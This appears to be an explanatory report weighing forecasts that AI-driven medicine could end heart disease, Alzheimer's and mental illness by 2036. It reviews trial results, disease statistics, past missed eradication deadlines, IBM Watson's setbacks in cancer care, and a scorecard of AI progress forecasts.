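The World Health Organization estimates that blocked heart arteries killed about 9 million people in 2021, 13% of all deaths worldwide. More than 300 million people have the condition. Annual deaths from it have risen by 2.7 million since 2000, largely because there are more old people.

Heart disease of all kinds caused about 680,000 American deaths in 2023, 22% of the total, and Americans have roughly 800,000 heart attacks a year. The American Heart Association's annual report, *2026 Heart Disease and Stroke Statistics*, has the latest national figures. 10News' *Heart disease, stroke deaths down* reports that deaths fell in 2023 after rising during the pandemic, but that high blood pressure and childhood obesity are becoming more common.

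Over the long term, the death rate from heart disease has fallen more than the rate from cancer. Between 1970 and 2022, the age-standardised death rate from heart disease among American adults fell by 66%, or about 2.1% a year, and the rate from heart attacks fell by almost 90%. Epidemiologists attributed about 47% of the fall in deaths from blocked arteries between 1980 and 2000 to treatment, including drugs after a heart attack and better emergency care. They attributed another 44% to lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure, less smoking and more exercise, after subtracting the harm done by rising obesity and diabetes.

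Progress has since slowed, and the heart disease death rate fell by only about 10% between 2010 and 2023. Deaths from heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms have become more common since 1970, partly because people who would once have died of a heart attack now survive with damaged hearts. Heart muscle hardly regrows, and unblocking an artery does not replace muscle that has died. To end heart disease, researchers would have to find a way to repair damaged hearts as well as prevent heart attacks.

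### How arteries become blocked

Most heart attacks begin with low-density lipoprotein (LDL), particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. Some get stuck in artery walls. Immune cells swallow them, fill with fat and die, and the debris builds up into a plaque under a layer of scar tissue. High blood pressure, smoking and diabetes speed this up. If the scar tissue tears, a clot forms over it and can block the artery within minutes, starving part of the heart of oxygen.

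Plaque starts building up in the arteries early in life. Army doctors examined the hearts of 300 American soldiers killed in the Korean War, whose average age was 22, and found signs of disease in the arteries of 77%. Most people who will have a heart attack before 2036 therefore already have plaques.

The best evidence that the duration of low LDL matters comes from people born with a less active version of PCSK9, a gene whose protein reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL. In one long-running American study, Black participants with such variants had LDL levels 28% lower than others and an 88% lower risk of coronary disease. Only about 85 people had the variants, so the 88% figure is imprecise, but later genetic studies also found that lifelong low LDL protects people much better than the same reduction begun in middle age.

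### New ways to lower cholesterol

Doctors can already copy the effect of these variants by injecting antibodies that block the PCSK9 protein. In the VESALIUS-CV trial, researchers tested one of these antibodies, evolocumab, against a placebo in more than 12,000 high-risk people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Over about four and a half years, evolocumab cut the risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease by 25%. It roughly halved LDL, a bigger reduction than the variants produce, but only for a few years and in people whose arteries were already diseased.

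A daily pill that blocks PCSK9 would be easier to take than an injection. Merck's version, enlicitide, lowered LDL cholesterol by more than half in a phase 3 trial with about 2,900 people. The trial was not designed to show whether the pill prevents heart attacks.

Eli Lilly is trying to turn the PCSK9 gene off permanently. Its treatment, VERVE-102, is a single infusion of tiny fat particles that carry gene-editing instructions to the liver, where they change one letter of the gene. In the first human trial, 35 people with inherited high cholesterol or early heart disease received one of six doses. At the highest dose, PCSK9 protein fell by an average of 88% and LDL cholesterol by 62%, according to Eli Lilly's *A single dose of Lilly's PCSK9 base editor, VERVE-102, reduced PCSK9* (2026).

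The company reported no serious side effects from the treatment, and the reductions have lasted up to 18 months so far. But 35 people are far too few to rule out rare harms, and median follow-up was only about nine months. The effect did not rise steadily with the dose. LDL fell by 45% at the third dose level and 33% at the fourth, though the difference may be chance in such small groups. Safety matters more here than for a pill, which patients can stop taking, because the edit can't easily be undone. Participants can join a follow-up study that lasts up to 15 years.

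### Cheap drugs that many people don't take

Most people who need lower cholesterol don't need gene editing. Statins are off patent and cost a few cents a day to make, and they reduce the risk of a heart attack or stroke by about a fifth for each millimole per litre (39 milligrams per decilitre) reduction in LDL cholesterol. Common blood pressure drugs are also off patent.

In a trial in rural Iran, offering people a daily pill made of old drugs reduced major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by about a third over five years. Researchers gave thousands of people aged 50 to 75 either health advice alone or the advice and a pill that combined aspirin, a statin and two blood pressure drugs. Of those who got only advice, 8.8% had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.9% of those offered the pill. Not everyone took the pill regularly, and those who did benefited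 more.

Yet most people who could benefit from these treatments don't get them. In surveys of 41 low- and middle-income countries, only about one in five people with a history of heart disease or stroke took a statin. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.4 billion adults have high blood pressure and that only about one in five of them has it under control. Even in the United States, roughly a third of people who have had a heart attack or stroke take no statin.

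Price is only part of the reason. High cholesterol and high blood pressure cause no symptoms for years, so some people don't know they need treatment and others see little reason to continue it. Some blame statins for muscle pain, although people given placebos in trials report almost as much. Many also live far from a clinic that could test them and renew a prescription every few months. A better statin discovered by AI would not solve any of these problems.

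### What another ten years could bring

If the US cancer death rate keeps falling at its average pace since 1991, it will be about 12% lower in 2036. At twice that pace, it would be 23% lower. A fall between the two seems plausible, as doctors use RAS drugs earlier, cell therapies cure a larger share of people with blood cancers, and, if current trials succeed, vaccines become available for a few more cancers. Tripling the pace would cut the rate by a third, as much as it fell over the previous 32 years, but more than 400,000 Americans would still die of cancer each year.

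Mark Goldsmith, the chief executive of Revolution Medicines, is more hopeful. According to AJMC (2026), he suggested that daraxonrasib's way of blocking RAS could eventually turn pancreatic cancer from a rapidly fatal disease into one that patients live with for a long time. He has an interest in saying so, but myeloma went through a similar change within about 25 years, and RAS mutations also drive many lung and bowel cancers. If he is right, many people who would now die within a year could live for several years, though they would still have cancer.

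The US death rate from heart disease would fall by about 19% in ten years at its average pace since 1970, but by only 7% or 8% at the slower pace since 2010. Countries where few people take statins or blood pressure drugs could see much larger declines. If the Iranian results held up elsewhere, getting a combined pill to most older adults could prevent up to a third of heart attacks and strokes among those who don't already take such drugs, without any new science.

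Sekar Kathiresan, who co-founded the company that developed VERVE-102 and is now a senior vice president at Eli Lilly, makes the most ambitious case. He thinks a single dose could change heart care "from chronic management to a one-time treatment". This would solve the biggest problem with today's drugs, which is that patients forget or stop taking them. If it proved safe and cheap enough to give to people in their twenties or thirties, it could eventually prevent most heart attacks.

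Lilly plans to start phase 2 by the end of 2026. At the average speeds given earlier, the remaining trials and the FDA's review would take about eight years, so approval would come in early 2035. According to epocrates, the researchers who ran the first trial estimate that the LDL reduction would cut most patients' cardiovascular risk by more than half if it lasted 20 years. Someone treated on the day of approval would reach 20 years in 2055.

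## How far is medicine from ending Alzheimer's disease and mental illness?

Researchers know what causes most heart attacks but still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's disease and most mental illness. Two drugs slow Alzheimer's modestly, and nothing yet stops it or restores what patients have lost. Treatment helps many people with depression or schizophrenia, but lasting recovery is less common. The best hope for 2036 is probably a drug that delays Alzheimer's in people who start taking it before symptoms appear. A large trial of this approach should finish in November 2027.

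### A growing number of patients

Dementia is a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life. About 57 million people had it in 2021, and nearly 10 million more develop it every year, according to WHO's *Dementia* (2026). Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause and may contribute to 60% to 70% of cases. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) estimates that about 7.4 million people in the United States have Alzheimer's dementia and expects nearly 13 million to have it by 2050. The Global Burden of Disease study has projected that about 153 million people worldwide will have dementia of all kinds by 2050.

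These projections mostly reflect ageing populations. At any given age, the risk of dementia has been falling in rich countries. A pooled analysis of long-running studies in Europe and North America found that the rate of new cases fell by about 13% a decade, probably because of better education and healthier hearts. Another 13% fall by 2036 would still leave the disease common.

### Amyloid and tau

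In the brains of people with Alzheimer's, protein fragments called amyloid clump into plaques outside the neurons, and an abnormal form of the protein tau builds up in tangles inside them. According to the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which has guided most drug development, amyloid sets off the changes in tau, which then damage and kill the neurons.

The best evidence that amyloid can start Alzheimer's disease is genetic. Some rare mutations that alter amyloid production almost guarantee the disease, often when people are in their forties or fifties. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and most of them develop dementia if they live long enough. But amyloid may be less important in someone who first becomes forgetful at 82.

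There are good reasons for doubt. Some people have plenty of amyloid and abnormal tau but never develop dementia, and nobody knows why. Tau also matches the location and severity of symptoms better than amyloid does. And most older patients have more than one brain disease. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) describes an autopsy study of 447 older people whose doctors believed they had Alzheimer's dementia. Only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's alone, 82% had them along with changes from at least one other type of dementia, such as damaged blood vessels, and 15% had a different type altogether. Even a perfect Alzheimer's drug might therefore leave many of these people with some dementia.

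The disease also starts long before symptoms appear. In people with the rare mutations, amyloid begins to rise on average 18.9 years before the first symptoms are expected. The brain starts using less glucose, its main fuel, about 14 years before, and starts shrinking about 5 years before. If the common form follows the same schedule, amyloid has been rising since about the end of 2017 in a person whose memory will begin to fail in November 2036. To prevent new cases by Amodei's deadline, doctors would have to treat people whose brains are already changing.

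### Two drugs that slow the disease

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that help the immune system clear amyloid from the brain. The FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. Each drug's maker tested it against a placebo in people with mild symptoms and confirmed amyloid. The main measure below is a scale from 0 to 18 on which doctors rate six abilities, including memory, judgement and personal care. Higher scores are worse. The lecanemab figures come from *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, by Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues.

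| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Treatment | Infusion every two weeks | Infusion every four weeks, ending early if scans showed little amyloid |
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
| Slowing of decline | 27% | 29% |
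| Brain swelling or fluid on scans | 12.6% | 24.0% |
| Reactions to the infusion | 26.4% | 8.7% |

Of the 205 people who had brain swelling on donanemab, 52 had symptoms. Investigators attributed three deaths in the donanemab group and one in the placebo group to the treatment. Patients on either drug need repeated brain scans, which makes it much harder to treat tens of millions of people.

Donanemab worked better in people with less tau, slowing decline by 36% on the same scale. That fits the idea that earlier treatment helps more. But both drugs removed a lot of amyloid, and patients still declined at about 70% of the usual speed. Either the damage no longer depends on amyloid by the time symptoms appear, or amyloid was never the main cause in many of these people, but we can't tell which from these trials.

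### Would patients notice?

In April 2026, a Cochrane review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants concluded that antibodies against amyloid had a "trivial" effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months. The review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, also reports that brain swelling affected 119 in every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 in 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers recommended that researchers look for other ways to treat Alzheimer's.

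Many Alzheimer's specialists objected to the review because 15 of its 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Maria Carrillo of the Alzheimer's Association told HealthDay that the review covered too broad a range of studies. She said the approved drugs slow decline by a clinically meaningful amount, and that results in ordinary clinics are similar to those in the trials.

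The critics are right about the averaging. Some of the older antibodies removed hardly any plaque, so we can learn little about lecanemab from their failure. But the two successful drugs don't look powerful even on their own, since the best average difference was only 0.70 points on an 18-point scale.

Experts disagree about how much that matters. Half a point can separate slight forgetfulness from memory loss that interferes with daily activities, according to *Clinical meaningfulness of anti‐amyloid therapies in early Alzheimer's disease*. The paper also warns that an average difference of that size does not mean every patient benefits. In the donanemab trial, researchers counted an individual's decline as meaningful if it reached one point in people with mild impairment, or two in those with mild dementia. An average of 0.45 could mean that everyone benefited a little, or that a few people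 benefited a lot and the rest not at all. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows how each patient would have done on the placebo.

Companies and doctors often convert the difference into time. Patients on lecanemab had declined as much after 18 months as the placebo group had after 11.4, so the drug appears to have delayed decline by 6.6 months. Hazan, Salemme and colleagues (2026) warn in *How should the results of Alzheimer's disease treatment trials be communicated* that patients may take this to mean six extra months of driving or living independently, which the trial did not measure. A family may not notice six months of decline at this stage of the disease.

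The gain would become much more noticeable if it kept growing. At 73% of the normal speed, a decline that usually takes five years would take almost seven. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports five-year data in which people who stayed on lecanemab had a 36% lower risk of moving to the next stage of the disease. But they were compared with people in separate observational studies, and patients who stay in a trial for five years may be healthier to begin with. Hazan and colleagues point out that estimates of the time saved after three years on lecanemab ranged from 6.8 to 8.9 months, depending on which outside group researchers used for comparison.

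### Drugs that target tau

The most promising new result is for diranersen, a Biogen drug injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. It interferes with the genetic instructions that cells use to make tau. In July 2026, Biogen presented the main results of a phase 2 trial in people with early Alzheimer's. *A new sort of Alzheimer's drug shows glimmers of promise* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that the drug lowered tau in the brain and slowed some memory loss. All three doses did better than the placebo after 18 months, but the higher doses did no better than the lowest, according to BioPharma Dive's *Alzheimer's disease*. Higher doses of an effective drug usually work better, at least up to a point, so this raises the chance that part of the benefit was luck. It may also be that the lowest dose was enough to get the full effect.

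In November, Biogen reported that patients on the lowest dose, 60 milligrams twice a year, had declined 38% less after 96 weeks than those who started on the placebo. At 76 weeks the difference had been 26%. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that the later gap was 1.09 points on the 18-point scale, larger than in either antibody trial. But the patients still got worse, and phase 2 effects often shrink in larger trials. Biogen plans to start phase 3 in 2027. At the average speeds given earlier, approval would come in about early 2032, which leaves time for a useful drug before the deadline but not for many failures.

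Other recent trials were disappointing. AR1001, a daily pill meant to increase blood flow to the brain, missed its main goal in a phase 3 trial with 1,535 patients. Its maker, AriBio, emphasised that decline was 31% slower in people who took it without other dementia drugs, but a benefit in one subgroup of an unsuccessful trial is weak evidence. In November 2025, Johnson & Johnson stopped a phase 2 trial of posdinemab, an antibody against tau, because it had not slowed decline. The same month, semaglutide, the diabetes and obesity drug, failed in two phase 3 trials with about 3,800 people. It improved some biological markers of Alzheimer's but did not help patients think or function better.

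Companies are still trying many approaches. Smith (2026), in *World Alzheimer Report 2026*, counts 158 drugs in 192 trials and estimates that the trials need 350,000 participants. Finding suitable volunteers is slow. For the main donanemab trial, researchers screened 8,240 people to enrol 1,736.

### Treating people before they have symptoms

Blood tests should make that search easier. Until recently, doctors needed a costly scan or a sample of spinal fluid to detect amyloid in a living patient. In 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's, for specialists to use in people aged 50 or over who already have symptoms. It compares a form of tau with a form of amyloid to show whether plaques are likely. Later that year the agency cleared a simpler test that family doctors can use to rule the disease out. Roche and Lilly now have another, which measures a form of tau called pTau217,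 according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

Testing healthy people for Alzheimer's makes sense only if doctors can act on the result. Lilly is testing whether they can by giving donanemab or a placebo to people aged 55 to 80 who have biological signs of Alzheimer's but no symptoms. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists about 3,000 participants, whom researchers may follow for more than six years. The trial began in August 2021 and should finish in November 2027, according to its registry entry.

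Earlier evidence is mixed. A trial reported in 2023 found that an older antibody, solanezumab, did not slow decline over about four and a half years in more than 1,100 symptom-free people with amyloid. Solanezumab did not clear existing plaques, so donanemab is a fairer test. A 2025 study of another antibody, gantenerumab, in people with the rare mutations was more encouraging. Among the 22 who had no symptoms at the start and took it longest, about eight years on average, the risk of developing symptoms seemed to fall by about half. The result could easily be wrong, because so few people were involved and there was no placebo group for most of that time.

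If Lilly's trial succeeds, it will be the best news for Amodei's Alzheimer's forecast since he made it. The drug might delay the disease by only a few years, but that would still prevent many cases, because people in their eighties often die of something else first. If the trial fails even though the drug clears the plaques, the case for amyloid as the main target will be much weaker.

Some prevention needs no new drug. UN News' *New guidance offers hope for reducing the global toll of dementia* (2026) reports that, according to WHO guidelines issued in July 2026, people could prevent or delay up to 45% of dementia cases by dealing with known risks throughout life. Researchers usually list smoking, high blood pressure and untreated hearing loss among these risks. The 45% is an upper limit that holds only if the risks cause the dementia that accompanies them. It also depends on reducing risks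 over whole lifetimes, so few of the gains from helping people now in their forties would appear by 2036.

### Preventing the disease and repairing the damage

Patients aged 65 and over live an average of four to eight years after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. If a drug ended all new cases at the end of 2033, and about a sixth of existing patients died each year, almost 60% of those patients would still be alive with the disease three years later.

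To help patients who have already lost neurons, researchers would need to replace the dead cells and reconnect the survivors, which is a different task from clearing a protein. The adult human brain makes few new neurons, if any. Memories seem to depend on particular connections between cells, so new cells might help someone learn again without restoring the memories the disease destroyed. No treatment close to approval replaces and reconnects neurons, and nothing published since 2024 gives much reason to be more hopeful about reversing the damage than Amodei was that year.

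### What counts as mental illness

More than a billion people, about one in seven, had a mental disorder in 2021, according to the World Health Organization. They included roughly 359 million people with anxiety disorders, 332 million with depression and 23 million with schizophrenia.

Because psychiatrists diagnose most of these conditions by symptoms alone, one diagnosis can cover very different patients. Under the American diagnostic manual, a person has major depression if at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or a loss of interest, last for two weeks and cause significant distress or difficulty. The criteria allow 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients may have only one symptom in common. One patient may sleep all day and overeat while another can neither sleep nor eat. They may well have different things wrong with them, and a drug that cured one could do nothing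 for the other.

This also makes research harder. Psychiatrists have no equivalent of the tumour sample that oncologists can check for mutations. If a trial of a new antidepressant includes patients with several unrelated illnesses, a drug that works very well for a tenth of them may appear barely to work.

### How well treatment works

Researchers count a patient as responding when symptoms improve by a set amount, and as in remission when few or no symptoms remain. The table gives typical results from large reviews of trials lasting weeks or months.

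| Outcome | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Depression: symptoms at least halved | About 50% | 35% to 40% |
| Schizophrenia: symptoms down by at least a fifth | 51% | 30% |
| Schizophrenia: symptoms at least halved | 23% | 14% |

Many people in these trials improved on a placebo, partly because depression often lifts by itself. For each outcome, only about one in every five to eleven patients improved because of the drug.

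Doctors can try another treatment when the first fails. In the largest study of this, American researchers offered nearly 3,700 people with depression up to four treatments in turn. About 37% went into remission after the first. The researchers estimated that 67% would eventually go into remission if nobody dropped out, but a 2023 reanalysis that followed the study's original plan more closely put the figure at 35%. Among people who had gone into remission on the first drug and stayed in contact, about a third relapsed within a year.

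Lasting recovery from schizophrenia is less common. A 2013 review of 50 studies found that about one patient in seven had few symptoms and managed well socially, with at least one of these improvements lasting two years or more. Current drugs mainly reduce hallucinations and delusions. They do much less for the lack of motivation and trouble with thinking that keep many patients from working.

### New treatments

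In September 2024 the FDA approved Cobenfy, the first schizophrenia drug in decades to work in a new way. Older drugs block receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, while Cobenfy stimulates muscarinic receptors instead. In one five-week trial in 252 hospital patients, symptom scores fell by 21.2 points on Cobenfy and 11.6 on placebo, on a scale from 30 to 210. The improvement was worthwhile, but most patients still had schizophrenia symptoms afterwards. In 2025 the drug narrowly missed its goal in a trial that added it to older medicines. Emraclidine, a rival drug that acts on one of the same receptors, failed in two phase 2 trials in November 2024.

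Cobenfy's history supports Amodei's view that good ideas often come late. Its main ingredient, xanomeline, reduced psychotic symptoms in Alzheimer's patients in the 1990s, but it caused so much nausea and vomiting that Eli Lilly dropped it. More than a decade later, researchers thought of combining it with trospium, an existing bladder drug that blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain. An AI trained on enough of the medical literature might have suggested the combination years earlier. Other such combinations may exist, though nobody knows how many.

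Some of the most striking results in treating depression come from stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses. In a 2021 trial, Stanford researchers treated patients who had not responded to other treatments. They used scans to find the right spot in each patient's brain and gave ten short sessions a day for five days. Within four weeks, 11 of the 14 patients who got the real treatment went into remission, compared with 2 of the 15 who got a sham version. The trial was tiny and too short to show how long the benefit lasts, but many patients recovered within days of researchers changing the activity of one brain circuit.

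### Can mental illness be cured?

Alheli Picazo's one-line objection reflects a serious argument that violence, debt and bereavement will keep triggering depression, anxiety and addiction, whatever medicine can do. Even if doctors cured every patient this year, they would have new ones next year.

Good evidence shows that people's circumstances affect their mental health. The World Health Organization estimated that anxiety and depression rose by about 25% worldwide in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, too fast for genetic change to explain. In Indonesia, economists found that cash payments to poor families reduced suicides by about 18%.

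What counts as mental illness is also partly a matter of judgement. American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973 and added prolonged grief to their diagnostic manual in 2022. A bereaved parent who is still overwhelmed after a year may need help, but ending that suffering with a pill would not obviously count as curing a disease.

Amodei's 2024 essay contains a reasonable reply. He guessed that illnesses such as depression and schizophrenia come from a mix of faulty biochemistry and problems in the brain's networks "at a high level", and that better tools would therefore make them very treatable. That can be true even when an event sets off the illness. Most people who live through a disaster do not develop post-traumatic stress disorder, so something must differ in those who do, and a treatment might change it.

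Amodei hopes that AI research will help explain the brain, and in support he cites a mechanism that researchers found first in artificial neural networks and later in the brains of mice. But researchers can read every value inside an artificial network, whereas in a living person they can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Without much better recordings, even a brilliant theorist would have little data to work with.

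Amodei has one strong historical example in his favour. In the early twentieth century, many asylum patients had general paresis, which caused delusions, dementia and eventually death. Researchers traced it to syphilis, and it almost disappeared after penicillin arrived in the 1940s. But general paresis had a single cause, and doctors now regard it as an infection. Nobody has found a comparable cause for schizophrenia, which studies have linked to hundreds of regions of DNA, most of them with tiny effects.

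Amodei's reply is strongest for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 80% of the variation in who develops schizophrenia, compared with less than 40% for depression. Genes alone don't determine who develops schizophrenia, however, since when one identical twin has it, the other develops it less than half the time. The argument from circumstances is strongest for milder depression, anxiety and addiction, which affect far more people. Nothing known about the brain rules out a cure for individual patients with any of these conditions. But to make mental illness a relic, medicine would also have to make almost everyone resistant to the events that trigger it.

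Amodei thought embryo screening could probably prevent most of these illnesses, but it could not do so by his deadline. A child born after screening in 2027 would be nine in 2036, and schizophrenia usually begins between the late teens and the early thirties. Screening would also not help the billion people who are already ill, most of whom do not get existing treatments. Researchers estimated that only about 9% of people with depression worldwide received minimally adequate care in 2021.

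## How have earlier forecasts of this kind fared?

Campaigners and officials have been setting dates for defeating cancer since 1969, and later set one for Alzheimer's disease. At every deadline that has passed, the disease was still common. By contrast, AI has generally improved faster than most experts expected. Amodei's prediction combines a disease forecast with an AI forecast, since he expects rapid progress in AI to end diseases.

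### Cancer by 1976

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which wanted more money for research, ran a newspaper advertisement telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. It asked why the country should not try to conquer the disease "by America's 200th birthday", in 1976. Cancer could then be "almost nonexistent", as smallpox, diphtheria and polio already were, which is very close to Amodei's "relics of the past". By the committee's count, drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer at the time. The committee quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought a cure was near and that doctors lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon.

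In January 1971, President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act. The act set no deadline, and neither did Nixon. In his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, he warned that medical research is "a notoriously uncertain enterprise" and that nobody could predict its pace with confidence. But the oncologist Otis Brawley told Retro Report that some people had predicted a solution by 1976. By 1975, television news was reporting that there was little to show for the money.

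In 1971 cancer killed 199 of every 100,000 Americans. According to UPI (2021), the rate rose to 215 in 1991 before falling to 146 in 2019, while the National Cancer Institute's annual budget grew 25-fold. The American Cancer Society's *A Half Century of Progress in ‘War on Cancer’* (2021) puts the decline over those 48 years at 27%, with falls of up to 70% for cervical and stomach cancer.

The comparison with the moon landing was misleading. Engineers already knew the physics they needed when the United States decided to go to the moon, but cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what makes a cell cancerous. A team in San Francisco reported only in 1976, the year of the deadline, that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from normal cells. Lung cancer deaths also kept rising because of cigarettes that people had smoked decades earlier.

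### Cancer by 2015

In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the National Cancer Institute, announced a goal "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). In an interview on the institute's website, *2015* (Miller, 2003), he explained that doctors would eliminate many cancers and control the rest, so that people would live with the disease instead of dying from it. He did not expect cancer to disappear in the foreseeable future. His goal was more modest than Amodei's prediction, and he allowed 12 years for it.

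His reasoning was similar, though. He thought knowledge about cancer was growing exponentially, and compared it to a penny that doubles daily and is worth more than $5 million by day 30. He also expected artificial intelligence, among other technologies, to speed up research. He said it had already helped scientists find patterns in blood proteins that seemed to reveal early ovarian cancer. Other researchers later had trouble reproducing that result, and the test never reached the market.

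As evidence of exponential growth, von Eschenbach cited the rise in published cancer papers from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That number had doubled roughly every nine years, far more slowly than a penny that doubles every day. Treatments also did not increase in proportion to papers. He mentioned that 100 cancer drugs were in phase 3 trials at the end of 2002, but that only a handful won approval each year.

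The National Cancer Institute still described its path as "certain" and its progress as "rapid" on its website. In *Director's Update*, von Eschenbach (2005) recounted that Senator Arlen Specter had asked that year what it would take to reach the goal five years early. CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose* defended the goal by attributing some of the doubt to people judging future progress by the pace of the 20th century. Amodei's defenders could say the same of his critics and might be right this time, but supporters of the earlier goal used that argument to defend a deadline that medicine then missed.

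Between 2000 and 2015, the cancer death rate fell 1.4% a year, according to *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction*. At that pace, it would have fallen about 16% between the announcement and the deadline. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

The first goal in HHS's *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease*, published in May 2012, was to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease by 2025. HHS planned to develop ways to delay the disease, reduce its symptoms and slow its progress. Its broader vision was a nation free of Alzheimer's.

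Congress backed the effort by raising annual federal funding for dementia research from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to *National Alzheimer's Project*, a June 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office. The money helped produce blood tests and the two antibodies that slow early disease. HHS reviewed the results after the deadline and conceded in its updated *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) that the disease "is not yet entirely preventable or treatable". That wording understates the shortfall, because no treatment has been shown to prevent or stop Alzheimer's.

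The project missed its goal mainly because scientists still did not understand the disease well enough. Officials and outside groups told GAO that progress towards a cure is unpredictable. The way HHS managed the project also made progress hard to judge. GAO found that HHS had set no measurable near-term targets for the project as a whole, and that in 2020 it had stopped publishing targets for some activities because compiling them was burdensome.

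Thirteen years were not enough to meet the project's goals of accurate diagnosis, prevention and treatment, and the deadline has since moved. HHS's *NAPA Recommendations 2026* (2026), a draft from July, includes a five-year milestone for meeting them.

### Halving the cancer death rate by 2047

In 2022 the White House relaunched the cancer moonshot, a programme Joe Biden first led as vice president, with a measurable goal. *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) set a target of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States by at least half over 25 years. Up to half of the death rate would remain if the target were met, although the slogan "end cancer as we know it" might suggest that cancer would disappear.

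To meet the Moonshot goal of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years, the rate must fall by about 2.7% a year. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute found that it was falling by 2.3% a year, which would leave it 44% lower by 2047, according to HealthDay's *More Action Needed to Hit Moonshot Goal of Halving Cancer Deaths* (2023). The researchers concluded that more people would need access to proven ways of preventing cancer deaths.

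Recent progress looks slower than that. The total decline since 1991 was 32% by 2019 and 34% by 2023, which implies that the rate fell by only about 1% a year or less in between. The pandemic, which caused Americans to miss more than 9.5 million cancer screenings, may explain part of the slowdown. KFF Health News' *World's Premier Cancer Institute Faces Crippling Cuts and Chaos* has since reported that scientists and other staff are leaving the National Cancer Institute. The official target is still reachable, but it requires only about a tenth of the 26% annual fall that Amodei's 2024 figures would require.

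### IBM's Watson

IBM's Watson, a computer system that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is the closest precedent for a technology company promising that its AI would transform cancer care, though IBM never set a date for ending cancer. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas hired IBM to build a system to advise its doctors, as part of a "mission to eradicate cancer", according to Fierce Biotech's *Clouded by MD Anderson audit, IBM Watson unveils new partnerships*. The hospital suspended the project in 2016 after paying outside firms more than $62 million.

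*4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* (Becker's Hospital Review) lists changes of focus among the project's main problems. The team started with leukaemia and later switched to lung cancer. IBM called the pilot a success, and staff told auditors that Watson's lung cancer recommendations agreed with experts' 90% of the time. But a system that usually agrees with experts adds little at a leading cancer hospital, which already has them, and MD Anderson's doctors never used Watson to treat patients.

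IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals around the world. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT that Scientific American carried, found that the system was still struggling to learn about different forms of cancer three years after its launch. KQED reported that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it, and doctors abroad complained that its advice suited American patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in 2022. Today's AI is far more capable than Watson, so the failure is weak evidence about what Claude can do, though it is better evidence that a large technology company can misjudge how hard medicine is.

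### A promise that nearly came true

Unlike these famous disappointments, the World Health Organization's smallpox campaign nearly met its deadline. It began in January 1967 with the aim of eradicating the disease in ten years, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, less than a year late.

Smallpox had an effective vaccine long before the eradication campaign began, so health workers had to find outbreaks and vaccinate people but did not need a new discovery. Even with good vaccines, success is far from certain. The World Health Organization, which led the smallpox campaign, set out in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000 and has still not finished. Cancer, Alzheimer's disease and most mental illness are harder targets because researchers still need major discoveries before a similar campaign can begin.

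### Forecasts of AI progress

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reported that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The table gives some of his examples.

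| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
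| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
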